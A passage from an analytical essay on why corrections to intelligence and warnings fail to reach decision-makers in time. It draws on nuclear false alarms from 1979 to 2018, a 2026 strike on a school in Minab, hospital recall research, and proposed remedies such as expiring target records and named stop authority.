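The sequence could discourage analysts whatever the real motive was, because a DIA analyst who finds that an earlier report was too favourable to the president has to decide whether to say so without knowing why Kruse lost his job. If Cohen's sources are right, fear arising from the same episode also explains why no review was written after Minab.

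### Not seen, not believed, or overridden

At least three problems may lead a decision-maker to act on an assessment that someone has already corrected, and they need different remedies.

| What happened | Example | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker never saw the correction | Tony Blair and the withdrawal notice of July 2003 | Deliver it directly and require a reply |
| The decision-maker saw it and did not believe it | An official who takes a recall for a political move | Give the evidence, preferably from the originator |
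| The decision-maker believed it and went ahead | Commanders who, by CNN's account, bypassed staleness warnings before Minab | Make a named person approve the exception and record why |

The wrong remedy can be useless. Another warning about old data would have done little for hurried commanders who had read the earlier warnings, and a rule about recording exceptions would not have helped Blair. Even Minab may not belong entirely in the last row, because a commander who knew that most old records were still accurate might have doubted that the warning applied to this target, and that doubt is closer to disbelief.

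The continued influence effect does not fit any of the rows. People affected by it have seen the correction, believe it and mean to comply. They need a replacement explanation, where one exists, and they need to work out their conclusion again from the remaining evidence. They can be hard to tell from people who quietly disbelieve the correction. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* lists willingness to accept a retraction among the factors that change the effect's size, so some of the students in such experiments may have thought the first message was true.

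After a disaster, the distinctions also affect who is blamed. This makes testimony unreliable, because an official who saw a warning and ignored it is safest saying he never saw it. A system log can show that someone opened a notice, but not that they understood it. Asking recipients to confirm that they understand adds less than it seems to, since nearly all the students in the plain-correction group could recall that the closet was empty. A more informative question is which targets a planner has changed because of the notice, and why she left the others alone.

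Overriding a correction can be the right decision. A commander who knows that a launcher's record is out of date may still have to strike if drone video shows the launcher preparing to fire. If the commander writes down the reason for the override, somebody can check later whether the commander acted on that kind of evidence or only because of a deadline.

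## Whether the correction arrives before the decision

A commander willing to believe a correction still has to receive it before she acts. In a missile alert she may have less than ten minutes, and all the recall notices and database updates described so far took much longer than that.

The best evidence on timing comes from false missile alarms, because officers logged some of them to the minute and the US government has declassified many of the records. None of the five alarms below involved modern AI, but in three of them an automated system falsely reported an attack, and people had to work out under pressure whether to believe it.

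### The race in numbers

A correction has to get through six stages and then win a race against the decision, which is the seventh. Let *p* be the chance of passing each of the six stages, *C* the total time the correction takes, and *D* the time until the decision. If the stages are independent of one another and of the timing:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^6 \times P(C < D)$$

If each of the six stages works 90% of the time, a correction gets through all six 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so almost half of all corrections would fail even without counting those that arrive too late.

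Suppose also that a correction takes 10 minutes on average and a decision takes 6, and that both times follow an exponential distribution. This means that the event is equally likely to happen in the next minute however long people have already waited. The correction then comes first in this share of cases:

$$P(C < D) = \frac{1/10}{1/10 + 1/6} = 0.375$$

Multiplying 53% by 37.5% gives an overall success rate of about 20%.

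These inputs are invented, though six minutes is realistic. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director. In the memoir, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, estimates that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

The exponential assumption favours slow organisations because it lets some corrections arrive within seconds. If every correction took exactly 10 minutes and every decision came after exactly 6, no correction would arrive in time. If decisions still came after exactly 6 minutes but correction times varied exponentially around a mean of 10, 45% of corrections would arrive in time.

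The stages are also unlikely to fail independently, since a rushed headquarters does worse at all of them. Suppose each stage works 99% of the time on half of all days and 81% of the time on the rest, which still averages 90%. About 94% of corrections then get through all six stages on good days and 28% on bad ones. The average rises to 61%, but a commander is most likely to need a correction on a bad day, when she probably has less time.

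Delaying the decision helps a lot, up to a point. If the average time to a decision rises from 6 minutes to 30, the correction arrives before the decision 75% of the time, and the overall success rate doubles to 40%. Even with unlimited time, the success rate would reach only 53%, because some corrections are never sent or are not believed.

### A simulated attack and a faulty chip

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, ran the American warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. It sent its analysis to two Pentagon command centres and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. When something looked like a launch, duty officers at the four posts held a conference call.

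*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), described three levels of call. In a Missile Display Conference, duty officers evaluated the data. A Threat Assessment Conference added senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference would have added the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

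On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live display. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) explains that operators saw the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile fields. The Pentagon's duty officer went straight to a Threat Assessment Conference.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), the official account given to Carter, reports that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who also received satellite and radar data directly, had noticed that those sensors had detected no missiles. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that officials had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment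 at eight minutes. If a president has three to seven minutes to decide, that difference could determine whether the correction arrives in time.

By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off. The president was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, whereas Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown's memo dates from the same month as the incident, but he had a reason to play it down.

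After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. This casts doubt on the usual explanation, that somebody loaded the wrong training tape.

The best-known anecdote is also uncertain. In Gates's telling, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. The early-morning hour fits June better, but the story reached print through Gates, years later.

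The alarm of 3 June 1980 is documented in more detail. The essay *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents that sometimes conflict, so some of the times are approximate.

| Minutes from the first false reading | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to board and start their engines |
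| 3 | NORAD reports all clear |
| 4 | With the display clear, SAC's crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon convenes a Missile Display Conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 24 | The Pentagon upgrades the call to a Threat Assessment Conference |
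| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

A 46-cent chip had caused the false alert. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, explains that NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route. NORAD could therefore honestly report that it saw no attack, but it could not see the false numbers it was sending to everyone else.

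According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the conference to the higher level nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false. The senators accepted that the upgrade was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 essay calls that explanation "way too generous". Whatever the officer intended, the upgrade triggered further precautions, including the takeoff of a command plane over the Pacific.

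The fault returned three days later, while NORAD was running the same configuration to find it. Software that NORAD had installed to catch a repeat failed to detect it, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD reported after three and a half minutes that there was no threat, and the conference ended after four, perhaps because the command posts had kept a voice line open since the first alarm. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the president's command plane did not move. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

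### Petrov and the five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that high clouds over a Montana missile base caused the false alarm by reflecting sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensors. The satellite, the sun and the base were almost exactly in line.

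Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the alert went automatically to the General Staff and that Petrov had ten minutes to judge it. He reported that it was false because he had learned to expect a massive American attack, and five missiles made no sense. He also said that ground radars had detected nothing.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. The radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, which gave about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were supposed to give about 30. The radars would also have detected nothing in the first minutes of a real attack, so Petrov had to judge mainly from the number of missiles reported.

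Chatham House suggests that Petrov may have decided by intuition before he was aware of any ambiguity. That is hard to reconcile with his own account in the Sun Journal, where he recalled being "not even close to 100 percent" sure and spending a terrifying 15 minutes waiting. He may have remembered more doubt than he felt at the time. Either way, he gave his superiors a firm judgement and left out any uncertainty. The omission was useful here, because "probably false" might have prompted them to prepare for war.

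The evidence does not establish that Petrov saved the world, as is popularly claimed. Several command centres stood between him and the Soviet leadership, and any of them might have caught the error. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told Russia Matters that Moscow's standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. If Moscow followed that procedure in 1983, the time available was much longer than ten minutes. Petrov could not rely on that, and his call removed a reason for anyone to escalate.

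### A warning that arrived weeks early

A correction can fail even when it is sent weeks before the decision. In December 1994 Norway sent Russia and other countries a letter saying it would launch a large research rocket to study the northern lights. A Washington Post investigation by David Hoffman, reprinted in the US Senate speech *NATO Expansion* (Roberts, 1998), found that the letter never reached the Russian radar crews. When the rocket was launched on 25 January 1995, an officer reported a ballistic missile.

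In Hoffman's account, the radar operators feared punishment for raising a false alarm and also feared missing a real attack, so they reported an unidentified missile. The general on duty passed the alert on because he did not want to be blamed for a disaster. For each person, passing on the uncertain alert was safer than resolving the doubt. The alert then supposedly activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. A Russian president had about eight minutes at that time to decide whether to retaliate.

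That last step is disputed. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the competing accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Podvig rated the danger three out of ten. He thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the day after. Yeltsin's government had a motive to publicize the briefcase, because the war in Chechnya was making its armed forces look weak. Podvig's version seems more likely, but the Russian records that could confirm it are not public.

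Norway's letter would have given a radar officer an innocent explanation to test. But its launch window was almost four weeks long, so he would still have had to decide whether the object he saw was the rocket it described.

A separate false report then reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Missile Attack’ on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (1995), a military source told the news agency Interfax that afternoon that Russia had shot down a combat missile. The rocket had landed safely more than six hours earlier. Interfax corrected the report about 50 minutes later, but it had already briefly moved the dollar against the German mark.

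### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency warned people across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way. According to MPR News (2018), a worker had mistaken a drill for a real attack because the drill's recorded message wrongly included the words "This is not a drill."

The agency's officials learned of the mistake at 8:10, when the alert appeared on their own phones. The Congressional Research Service (2018) records that US Pacific Command confirmed there had been no launch. Representative Tulsi Gabbard announced on Twitter at 8:19 that the alarm was false, a minute before the agency did. The alert system, which had caused the panic, did not carry the correction until 8:45.

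Several small gaps account for the 38-minute delay. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm, according to KSL's *Hawaii wasn't ready to handle missile threat alert*. ABC7 reports that it also sought authorisation from FEMA, the federal emergency agency, but did not reach it until 8:30. According to Civil Beat (2018), an inspector general found that FEMA did not require suppliers of alert software to include a way to cancel an alert. The agency could stop the alert from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range, but this did not tell people who had already read it that it was false.

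All the key government officials knew early that the alert was false, but the decisions fell to residents, many of whom had to choose what to do long before the correction at 8:45. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators that the delay had made the panic worse.

### What stopped the alarms

Each of the five alarms involved several decisions with different deadlines, and the correction usually came too late for the early ones. The model's 20% may therefore be less pessimistic than it looks, even though none of the alarms ended in an attack.

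| Alarm | Time to the correction | What it came too late to stop | What it came in time to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Under 6 or 8 minutes | Fighters and a command plane taking off | A conference with the president |
| 3 June 1980 | 3 minutes to "all clear", 32 to the end of the conference | Bomber engines starting | Bombers taking off |
| 1983 | Within about 10 minutes | The alert reaching the General Staff | Any known military response |
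| 1995 | Minutes, with no agreed figure | The alert passing up the chain | Any launch order |
| 2018 | 13 minutes on social media, 38 by alert | Residents seeking shelter | Little beyond further panic |

The American command posts also had separate access to the evidence against the alarm. In 1979 and 1980, officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see for themselves that the satellites had detected no launches, so nobody had to send them a notice. The model assumes a single chain in which somebody finds the error, sends a notice and gets it believed.

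That worked because the sensors detected different things. Satellites picked up the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars tracked a solid object, so a cloud that caused a false alarm in an infrared sensor would not affect a radar. Suppose each type of sensor falsely reports an attack once in 1,000 checks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million checks. The errors are no longer independent if both signals pass through one faulty computer, which is why the direct feeds mattered.

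The conferences filtered out most alarms before they reached anyone who could order an attack. From January 1979 to June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a Threat Assessment Conference and none to a Missile Attack Conference. One of the four, in March 1980, concerned real Soviet missiles. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the call ended after five minutes, once the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. But SAC had already changed its readiness two minutes before the call began.

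Precautions of that kind give a commander more time, because a bomber with its crew aboard and its engines running can wait longer than one whose crew is asleep. The commander then has less reason to act on a doubtful warning. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's response on those grounds. But an adversary may see the preparations and respond with its own. Journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether two false alarms could reinforce each other in this way, and an unnamed official would not rule it out.

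SAC later accepted a slower response to warnings. NORAD's talking points, *3/6 June False Indications*, describe a new rule that SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors had reported an attack directly.

### A sound system or a lucky one

Brown concluded in 1979 that the warning system "corrects errors" before they cascade. Hart and Goldwater similarly judged that the 1980 alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the bad data and there were many more steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack.

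The records support much of this. Luck alone is unlikely to explain why people at several posts noticed the anomalies without help, why the same checks worked repeatedly, and why no president had to make a decision.

Critics reply that the outcome depended on when the faults occurred. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, pointed out that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have gone much worse. If the chip had failed on the night of the March 1980 test, the false numbers would have appeared while satellites were detecting real launches, and officers could not have dismissed the display on the grounds that the sensors had detected nothing.

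Brown also became less confident. In November 1979 he told Carter that a ban on connecting test computers without warning had eliminated the risk of the same accident. After a different fault in June 1980, he called the situation "very serious" and wanted to keep repeated false alarms from leading people to ignore a real one. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, blamed poor management and inadequate computers. A later GAO review found that the false events had not stopped.

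The number of alarms is too small to settle the argument. A system that failed in 53% of Threat Assessment Conferences would still get through four of them safely about one time in 20. Nobody seriously proposes a rate that high, because the officers' reasoning was sound. But a system that failed in 2% of evaluations would get through 147 of them safely about as often. The record alone cannot rule out that rate, which would be dangerously high when a failure could mean nuclear war.

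The critics' argument about the future is stronger, because the safeguards depend on conditions that can change. The sensors must be independent, the false attack must look odd, and somebody must have time to check. American war plans create pressure to shorten that time. According to the National Security Archive (2019), planners have long given high priority to striking an enemy's most urgent targets as fast as possible after a warning.

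### Whether AI adds time or uses it up

There appears to be no public record of a nuclear false alarm involving a language model or a modern vision model, so the argument about AI rests on these older cases and on what has happened in conventional war.

AI could help by finding errors faster. In 1979, officers needed up to a minute to notice that the sensors contradicted the display, and another five to seven minutes to agree on it officially. Software could make the comparison in a second and show every command post the same discrepancy. In Hawaii, it could have prepared a cancellation before anyone asked for one.

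Whether that helps depends on what happens to the deadline. The table applies the model from the start of this section, with each of the six stages still working 90% of the time.

| Effect of AI | Average correction time | Average decision time | Correction comes first | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 37.5% | 20% |
| Checking takes half as long | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 55% | 29% |
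| Checking and deciding both take half as long | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 37.5% | 20% |
| Only deciding takes half as long | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 23% | 12% |

If leaders use faster analysis to decide sooner, a correction has no more time to reach them. In the 2026 war with Iran, commanders appear to have used much of the time that software saved to strike more targets. Nuclear warning is different, because a missile's flight time limits how long leaders have to decide, and no leader gains from launching early in response to an attack that may not exist. But a leader who expects to lose her missiles within minutes may still feel she cannot wait, and a faster, more polished assessment could make acting on it seem safer.

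AI could also make errors harder to recognise. Officers in 1980 distrusted a display of random numbers. The 2023 essay on those alarms raises the question of what they would have done with a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI. They could have called NORAD, but that might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its conclusion. In terms of the model, AI would then shorten the time to produce an assessment but lengthen the time to correct one.

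Such a system would probably have a good record. Officers would have good reason to trust a warning model that had been right for years, just as the West Point cadets deferred more readily to a well-tested adviser. The model's first serious error would then come when officers were least inclined to doubt it.

A model that combines satellite and radar data could weaken the best safeguard. If the model's own faults cause it to report a false attack once in 10,000 checks, and officers see only the combined result, the chance of a false confirmation rises from one in a million to about one in 10,000. If they keep the direct feeds and treat the model's result as one more source, the safeguard weakens much less.

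Governments often answer these worries by promising to keep a human in charge. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that AI should not be "making the decisions" about nuclear use. According to the 2023 essay, people must stay in the loop, but this probably doesn't guarantee much, since they already base decisions on what computers show them and tend to follow their checklists. The essay places more emphasis on the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures. Petrov, the usual example of what a person adds, rejected the alarm largely because five missiles made no sense as an attack. If the software had wrongly reported 500, he would have had to wait for the radars.

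## Ways to make corrections arrive, and how well they work

After the strike on the school in Minab, US Central Command worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report of September 2026. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database on its own, so anyone who uses that database through another system may see the old entry.

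Nobody has published figures on how well these changes work on intelligence networks, and there appear to be no public trials. The best measurements come from hospitals, manufacturers and scientific publishing, where people have counted how many corrections arrive and tracked what happens next.

### Comparing target records with maps and recent images

After Minab, some targeting experts proposed an automatic cross-check against public maps and recent satellite images. Such a check helps find the error, which is the first stage.

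Before Minab, software compared images only late in the process, if at all. Semafor reports that human reviewers would normally look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if they noticed an anomaly. A reviewer who noticed nothing odd about the school would not have requested the comparison that could have shown the change. It would be safer to run the comparison on every record and give reviewers the mismatches.

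Hospitals use a similar check. Nurses scan the barcodes on a patient's wristband and on a drug, and software compares both with the prescription. Eric Poon and colleagues reported in 2010 that nurses made errors other than timing errors in 11.5% of administrations without the scanner and 6.8% with it. That is a large improvement, but a public map is usually a worse reference than a prescription, because maps can be wrong and an enemy could edit one to put a school on top of a missile depot. A mismatch should therefore prompt a recheck, and a person should decide whether to remove the target.

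Checking a target list for outdated entries mostly takes analysts' time. Suppose a command has 10,000 fixed targets, of which 50 have become civilian. A check that catches 90% of the changed sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others would find 45 real changes among about 540 flags. At ten minutes per flag, ten analysts could examine them all in about nine hours, which is a short time before a planned campaign. The check would still miss five changed sites, and analysts who find that 11 of every 12 flags are false may start dismissing them too quickly.

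### Records that expire

An expiry lock would block the use of out-of-date target records instead of only warning about them. Commanders bypassed such warnings before Minab. Each record would carry the date of its last check and a maximum age, perhaps an hour for a mobile launcher and a year for a building. Once a record passed that age, the software would not add the target to a strike list until somebody rechecked it. The lock mainly helps at the database stage, but it also makes a warning harder to ignore.

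AI targeting platforms can already flag how recent their data is and prompt users to verify it with newer imagery, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. The institute argues that if planners did feed old data into such a platform, the error was preventable. But a prompt doesn't ensure that anyone checks the data if a commander can dismiss it.

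A hospital trial shows both the benefit and the danger of a block. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published an experiment with 1,981 clinicians, some of whom were almost completely blocked from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. The blocked clinicians gave up the second drug in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

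Expiry rules could also empty a target list in a crisis. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before Maven. If 500 of 1,000 records had expired and each recheck took 15 minutes, 20 analysts would need a little over six hours. At two hours each, they would need 50 hours, and commanders would probably switch off the lock.

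Checking records in peacetime would avoid most of this. A database of 50,000 buildings, each with a one-year limit, would need about 137 rechecks a day. At 15 minutes each, that is work for four or five people. The limits would have to be staggered, because records imported on the same day would otherwise expire together.

Commanders would still need a way to override the lock when they had other evidence, such as live video of a launcher. The software could require a name and a reason for each override, and it should also have the person record what they rechecked. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times without updating its record, so a button marked "reviewed" would have renewed the error for another year. Asking staff for a recent image of each building would have been much better.

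### Notices that require an answer

In an acknowledged recall, each recipient must confirm receiving the notice. If she does not answer within a set time, a duty officer phones her and then her superior. This repairs the delivery stage, but only for people on the distribution list. It might have helped Geoff Hoon, whose office received the British withdrawal notice of July 2003, but not Tony Blair, whose office never received it.

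Hospitals have long experience with this problem, since a doctor who orders a scan may have moved on to other patients when the result arrives. In 2009 Hardeep Singh and colleagues followed 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at a US veterans' medical centre and found that clinicians left 18% of them unacknowledged. But acknowledging an alert made little difference to whether timely follow-up happened. About 7% of acknowledged alerts lacked it, against 10% of unacknowledged ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

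Two other findings are more useful for designing recalls. When an alert went to two clinicians, the odds that nobody followed it up in time were about twice as high, probably because each assumed the other would act. When the radiologist also spoke to somebody directly, the odds were about one-eighth as high. Radiologists may have phoned about the most alarming scans, which doctors would have followed up anyway, so the call itself may have had a smaller effect. Still, a recall that could affect a strike should have one named person responsible for acting on it, and somebody should phone that person.

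Requiring people to acknowledge every notice would soon cause alert fatigue, where they dismiss warnings because they get too many. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides were probably reasonable, but the habit makes it easier to miss an important alert. An agency could require acknowledgement only for substantive recalls, and only from people who had opened the report or had a pending action that relied on it.

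The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for product recalls provide for "effectiveness checks", which test whether recipients got the notice and acted on it. To limit the work, the company contacts all recipients, 10%, 2% or none, depending on the hazard. An intelligence agency could copy this fairly easily by contacting every recipient when a recalled report supports a planned strike, and a sample when it supports a background paper.

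### Registers of who used a report

A correction notice can reach only the people its sender knows to contact. A register would record who opened a report, who copied it and which later products drew on it, including chatbot answers. This would make it easier to deliver corrections and redo conclusions that relied on the report.

A shared digital register can make tracing much faster. In a test that Walmart publicised in 2017, the retailer took almost seven days to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm using existing records, and 2.2 seconds using a shared digital register. This was a company demonstration with one product and cooperative suppliers, and the timings excluded the time suppliers had spent recording each step.

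Users may not act on a correction even when they can be found. Carmakers have unusually good records of who owns their vehicles, because owners have to register them with the authorities. But the GAO reported in 2011 that on average only about 65% of recalled vehicles in the United States were repaired.

In scientific publishing, the closest equivalent to a derived product is a review or medical guideline that relies on a retracted study. Alison Avenell and colleagues identified 88 reviews and guidelines that cited 27 retracted clinical trials, and judged that removing those trials would probably change the findings of 45. They emailed the contact authors up to three times. About half replied, but a year later only nine of the 88 reviews and guidelines had a published notice about the problem.

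Classified networks should be better than scientific publishing at getting documents corrected, because a commander can order staff to make a correction and a journal reader cannot. Tracing where a report has been used will probably be harder, because scientific citations are public, whereas an intelligence report may have gone to a unit whose interest in the subject is itself secret.

The strongest objection to a central register is that a spy who obtained it could learn of a planned operation without needing the reports, for example from a list of everyone who had read about one Iranian port. It would be safer for each network to keep its own log. The originator could send the recalled report's serial number to a custodian on each network, who would look for the report's users locally and report back only how many had responded. But the originator would have to trust custodians whose work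 it could not inspect.

Secrecy could also leave more networks to search for outdated reports. According to Cohen, the Pentagon and Central Command have increasingly restricted even basic planning details that the services used to share. Each restriction may protect an operation, but it also creates another place where an old report can remain.

### Somebody with the power to stop

All these remedies depend on someone being able to halt the action. On the USS Gettysburg, word of friendly fire circulated for almost five minutes without anyone ordering a cease-fire. Naming a person with authority to halt a strike, and a deputy for when that person is asleep, would mainly fix failures in the last two stages, changing course and doing so in time.

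The best-known evidence for such authority again comes from hospitals. In 2006 Peter Pronovost and colleagues described a programme in about 100 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, to prevent infections from catheters in large veins. It included a short list of hygiene steps, and staff could stop a doctor who skipped one unless the case was an emergency. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The programme had several other parts and no control group, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from letting staff stop doctors.

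Armed forces would need a similar exception for emergencies. When a correction concerns a building, waiting an hour usually does little harm, so the rule could be to hold the strike until somebody resolves the doubt. But a crew that believes a missile is approaching could be killed if it holds fire.

The United States has been reducing the number of people who might raise such doubts. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a wider Pentagon programme, which had called for mapping where civilians were in real time, ended in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians. They may be right, but people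 who worked on a programme tend to think well of it. Neither article shows that the programme's staff could have halted a strike themselves.

Brian Hudson proposes a broader power in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and a public explanation of the system's role. He compares this to how software companies stop releasing new features once a service has failed too often.

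Such a rule could not have saved the school, but it could have made somebody check other records for the same defect before the next strikes. However, commanders could go on using the old data through another system, and suspending Maven might even remove the cross-checks that Central Command has since added. A narrower rule would suspend strikes on targets with the same kind of record, whichever software displayed them.

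### The legal duty to cancel an attack

International law already requires armed forces to halt an attack in some cases. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm.

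Britain and almost every other NATO member are parties to the protocol, but the United States and Turkey are not. Iran has signed it without ratifying it. States outside a treaty can still have the same duty under customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding. Just Security treats Article 57 as custom that binds the United States, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* applies its duty to cancel or suspend attacks to the war there. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also lists the duty as custom, and its version requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack.

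The phrase "becomes apparent" is difficult because it doesn't specify to whom. In Minab, the change was apparent to an analyst in 2019, but perhaps not to anyone who approved the strike in 2026. On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel arises only when somebody planning, ordering or carrying out the attack learns the truth. An analyst with no part in the attack would have no separate duty under this clause to make sure a note reached those people.

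But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, and according to Just Security this duty applies throughout planning and execution. A military that leaves known corrections where its targeting staff cannot find them would struggle to show that it had taken constant care or done everything feasible to verify the target. This is an inference, since Article 57 does not mention databases or notices. A government could answer that feasibility depends on time and resources, but that defence is stronger in a sudden battle than when the target had been a school for about a decade.

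When assigning individual blame, the United States judges a commander by whether a good-faith belief was reasonable given the information available at the time. That is fair to the commander, but it means a broken correction system can protect the people it misinforms, because someone who never received an analyst's correction is easier to excuse than someone who read it and acted anyway.

The duty can also arise between missile strikes. After the first missile struck, the school's principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Investigators still have to establish whether anyone reassessed the target after the first impact, or could have done so. Newer Tomahawk missiles can accept a new target in flight, so there may still be a chance to correct an error after launch.

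According to Just Security, US targeting doctrine requires current data and forbids officers from accepting an old database label without checking it. But target vetting remains optional, and an expiry lock would make it much harder to skip.

### Rehearsing a recall and measuring the result

The simplest way to find out whether recalls work is to send a test recall, as food companies routinely do. The widely used BRCGS food safety standard has factories test at least once a year whether they can trace a product within four hours. European rules call for medicine manufacturers to check their recall arrangements both during and outside office hours. Such rehearsals do find wrong phone numbers, but there seems to be little research on whether they improve real recalls.

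An intelligence agency could recall a harmless exercise report and record three measures:

- the share of recipients who learned of the recall before the decision that relied on the report;
- the median correction delay, counted from the first sign of the error;
- the share of derived products that nobody had corrected, withdrawn or confirmed as still valid after a week.

Suppose a report goes to 40 recipients. An analyst notices an error at 6 a.m. on Monday, the originator issues a recall at 10 a.m., and a commander makes a decision at 6 p.m.

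| Hours since the first sign | Recipients who learn of the recall | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Over 6, up to 12 (the decision) | 10 | 22 |
| Over 12, up to 24 | 8 | 30 |
| Over 24, up to 168 (one week) | 5 | 35 |
| Not within a week | 5 | 40 |

By the time of the decision, 22 of the 40 recipients know about the correction, so the share reached is 55%. The median delay is halfway between the delays for the 20th and 21st recipients to learn of it. If those delays are 10 and 11 hours, the median is 10.5 hours. The calculation has to include the five recipients who did not learn within the week, ranked last. Leaving them out would make the agency look faster, because the median would then be the delay for the 18th of 35 people, which is 9 hours.

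The recipients had written 25 products derived from the report. After a week they had dealt with 16, leaving 9 of 25 (36%) uncorrected. If a later search finds five more uncorrected products that the register missed, the figure rises to 14 of 30 (47%). By the same measure, about 90% of the reviews and guidelines Avenell studied were still uncorrected after a year.

A recall that reaches 55% of recipients in time still does not protect anyone at the target if the commander is among the other 18. The agency should therefore record separately whether the notice reached the person who could stop the action.

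Exercises can themselves cause false alarms. A test scenario caused NORAD's false alarm of November 1979, and a badly worded drill led to the Hawaii alert of 2018. An exercise should use an invented report that no real operation relies on, and every copy should carry an exercise label that software can recognise.

### Forged recalls

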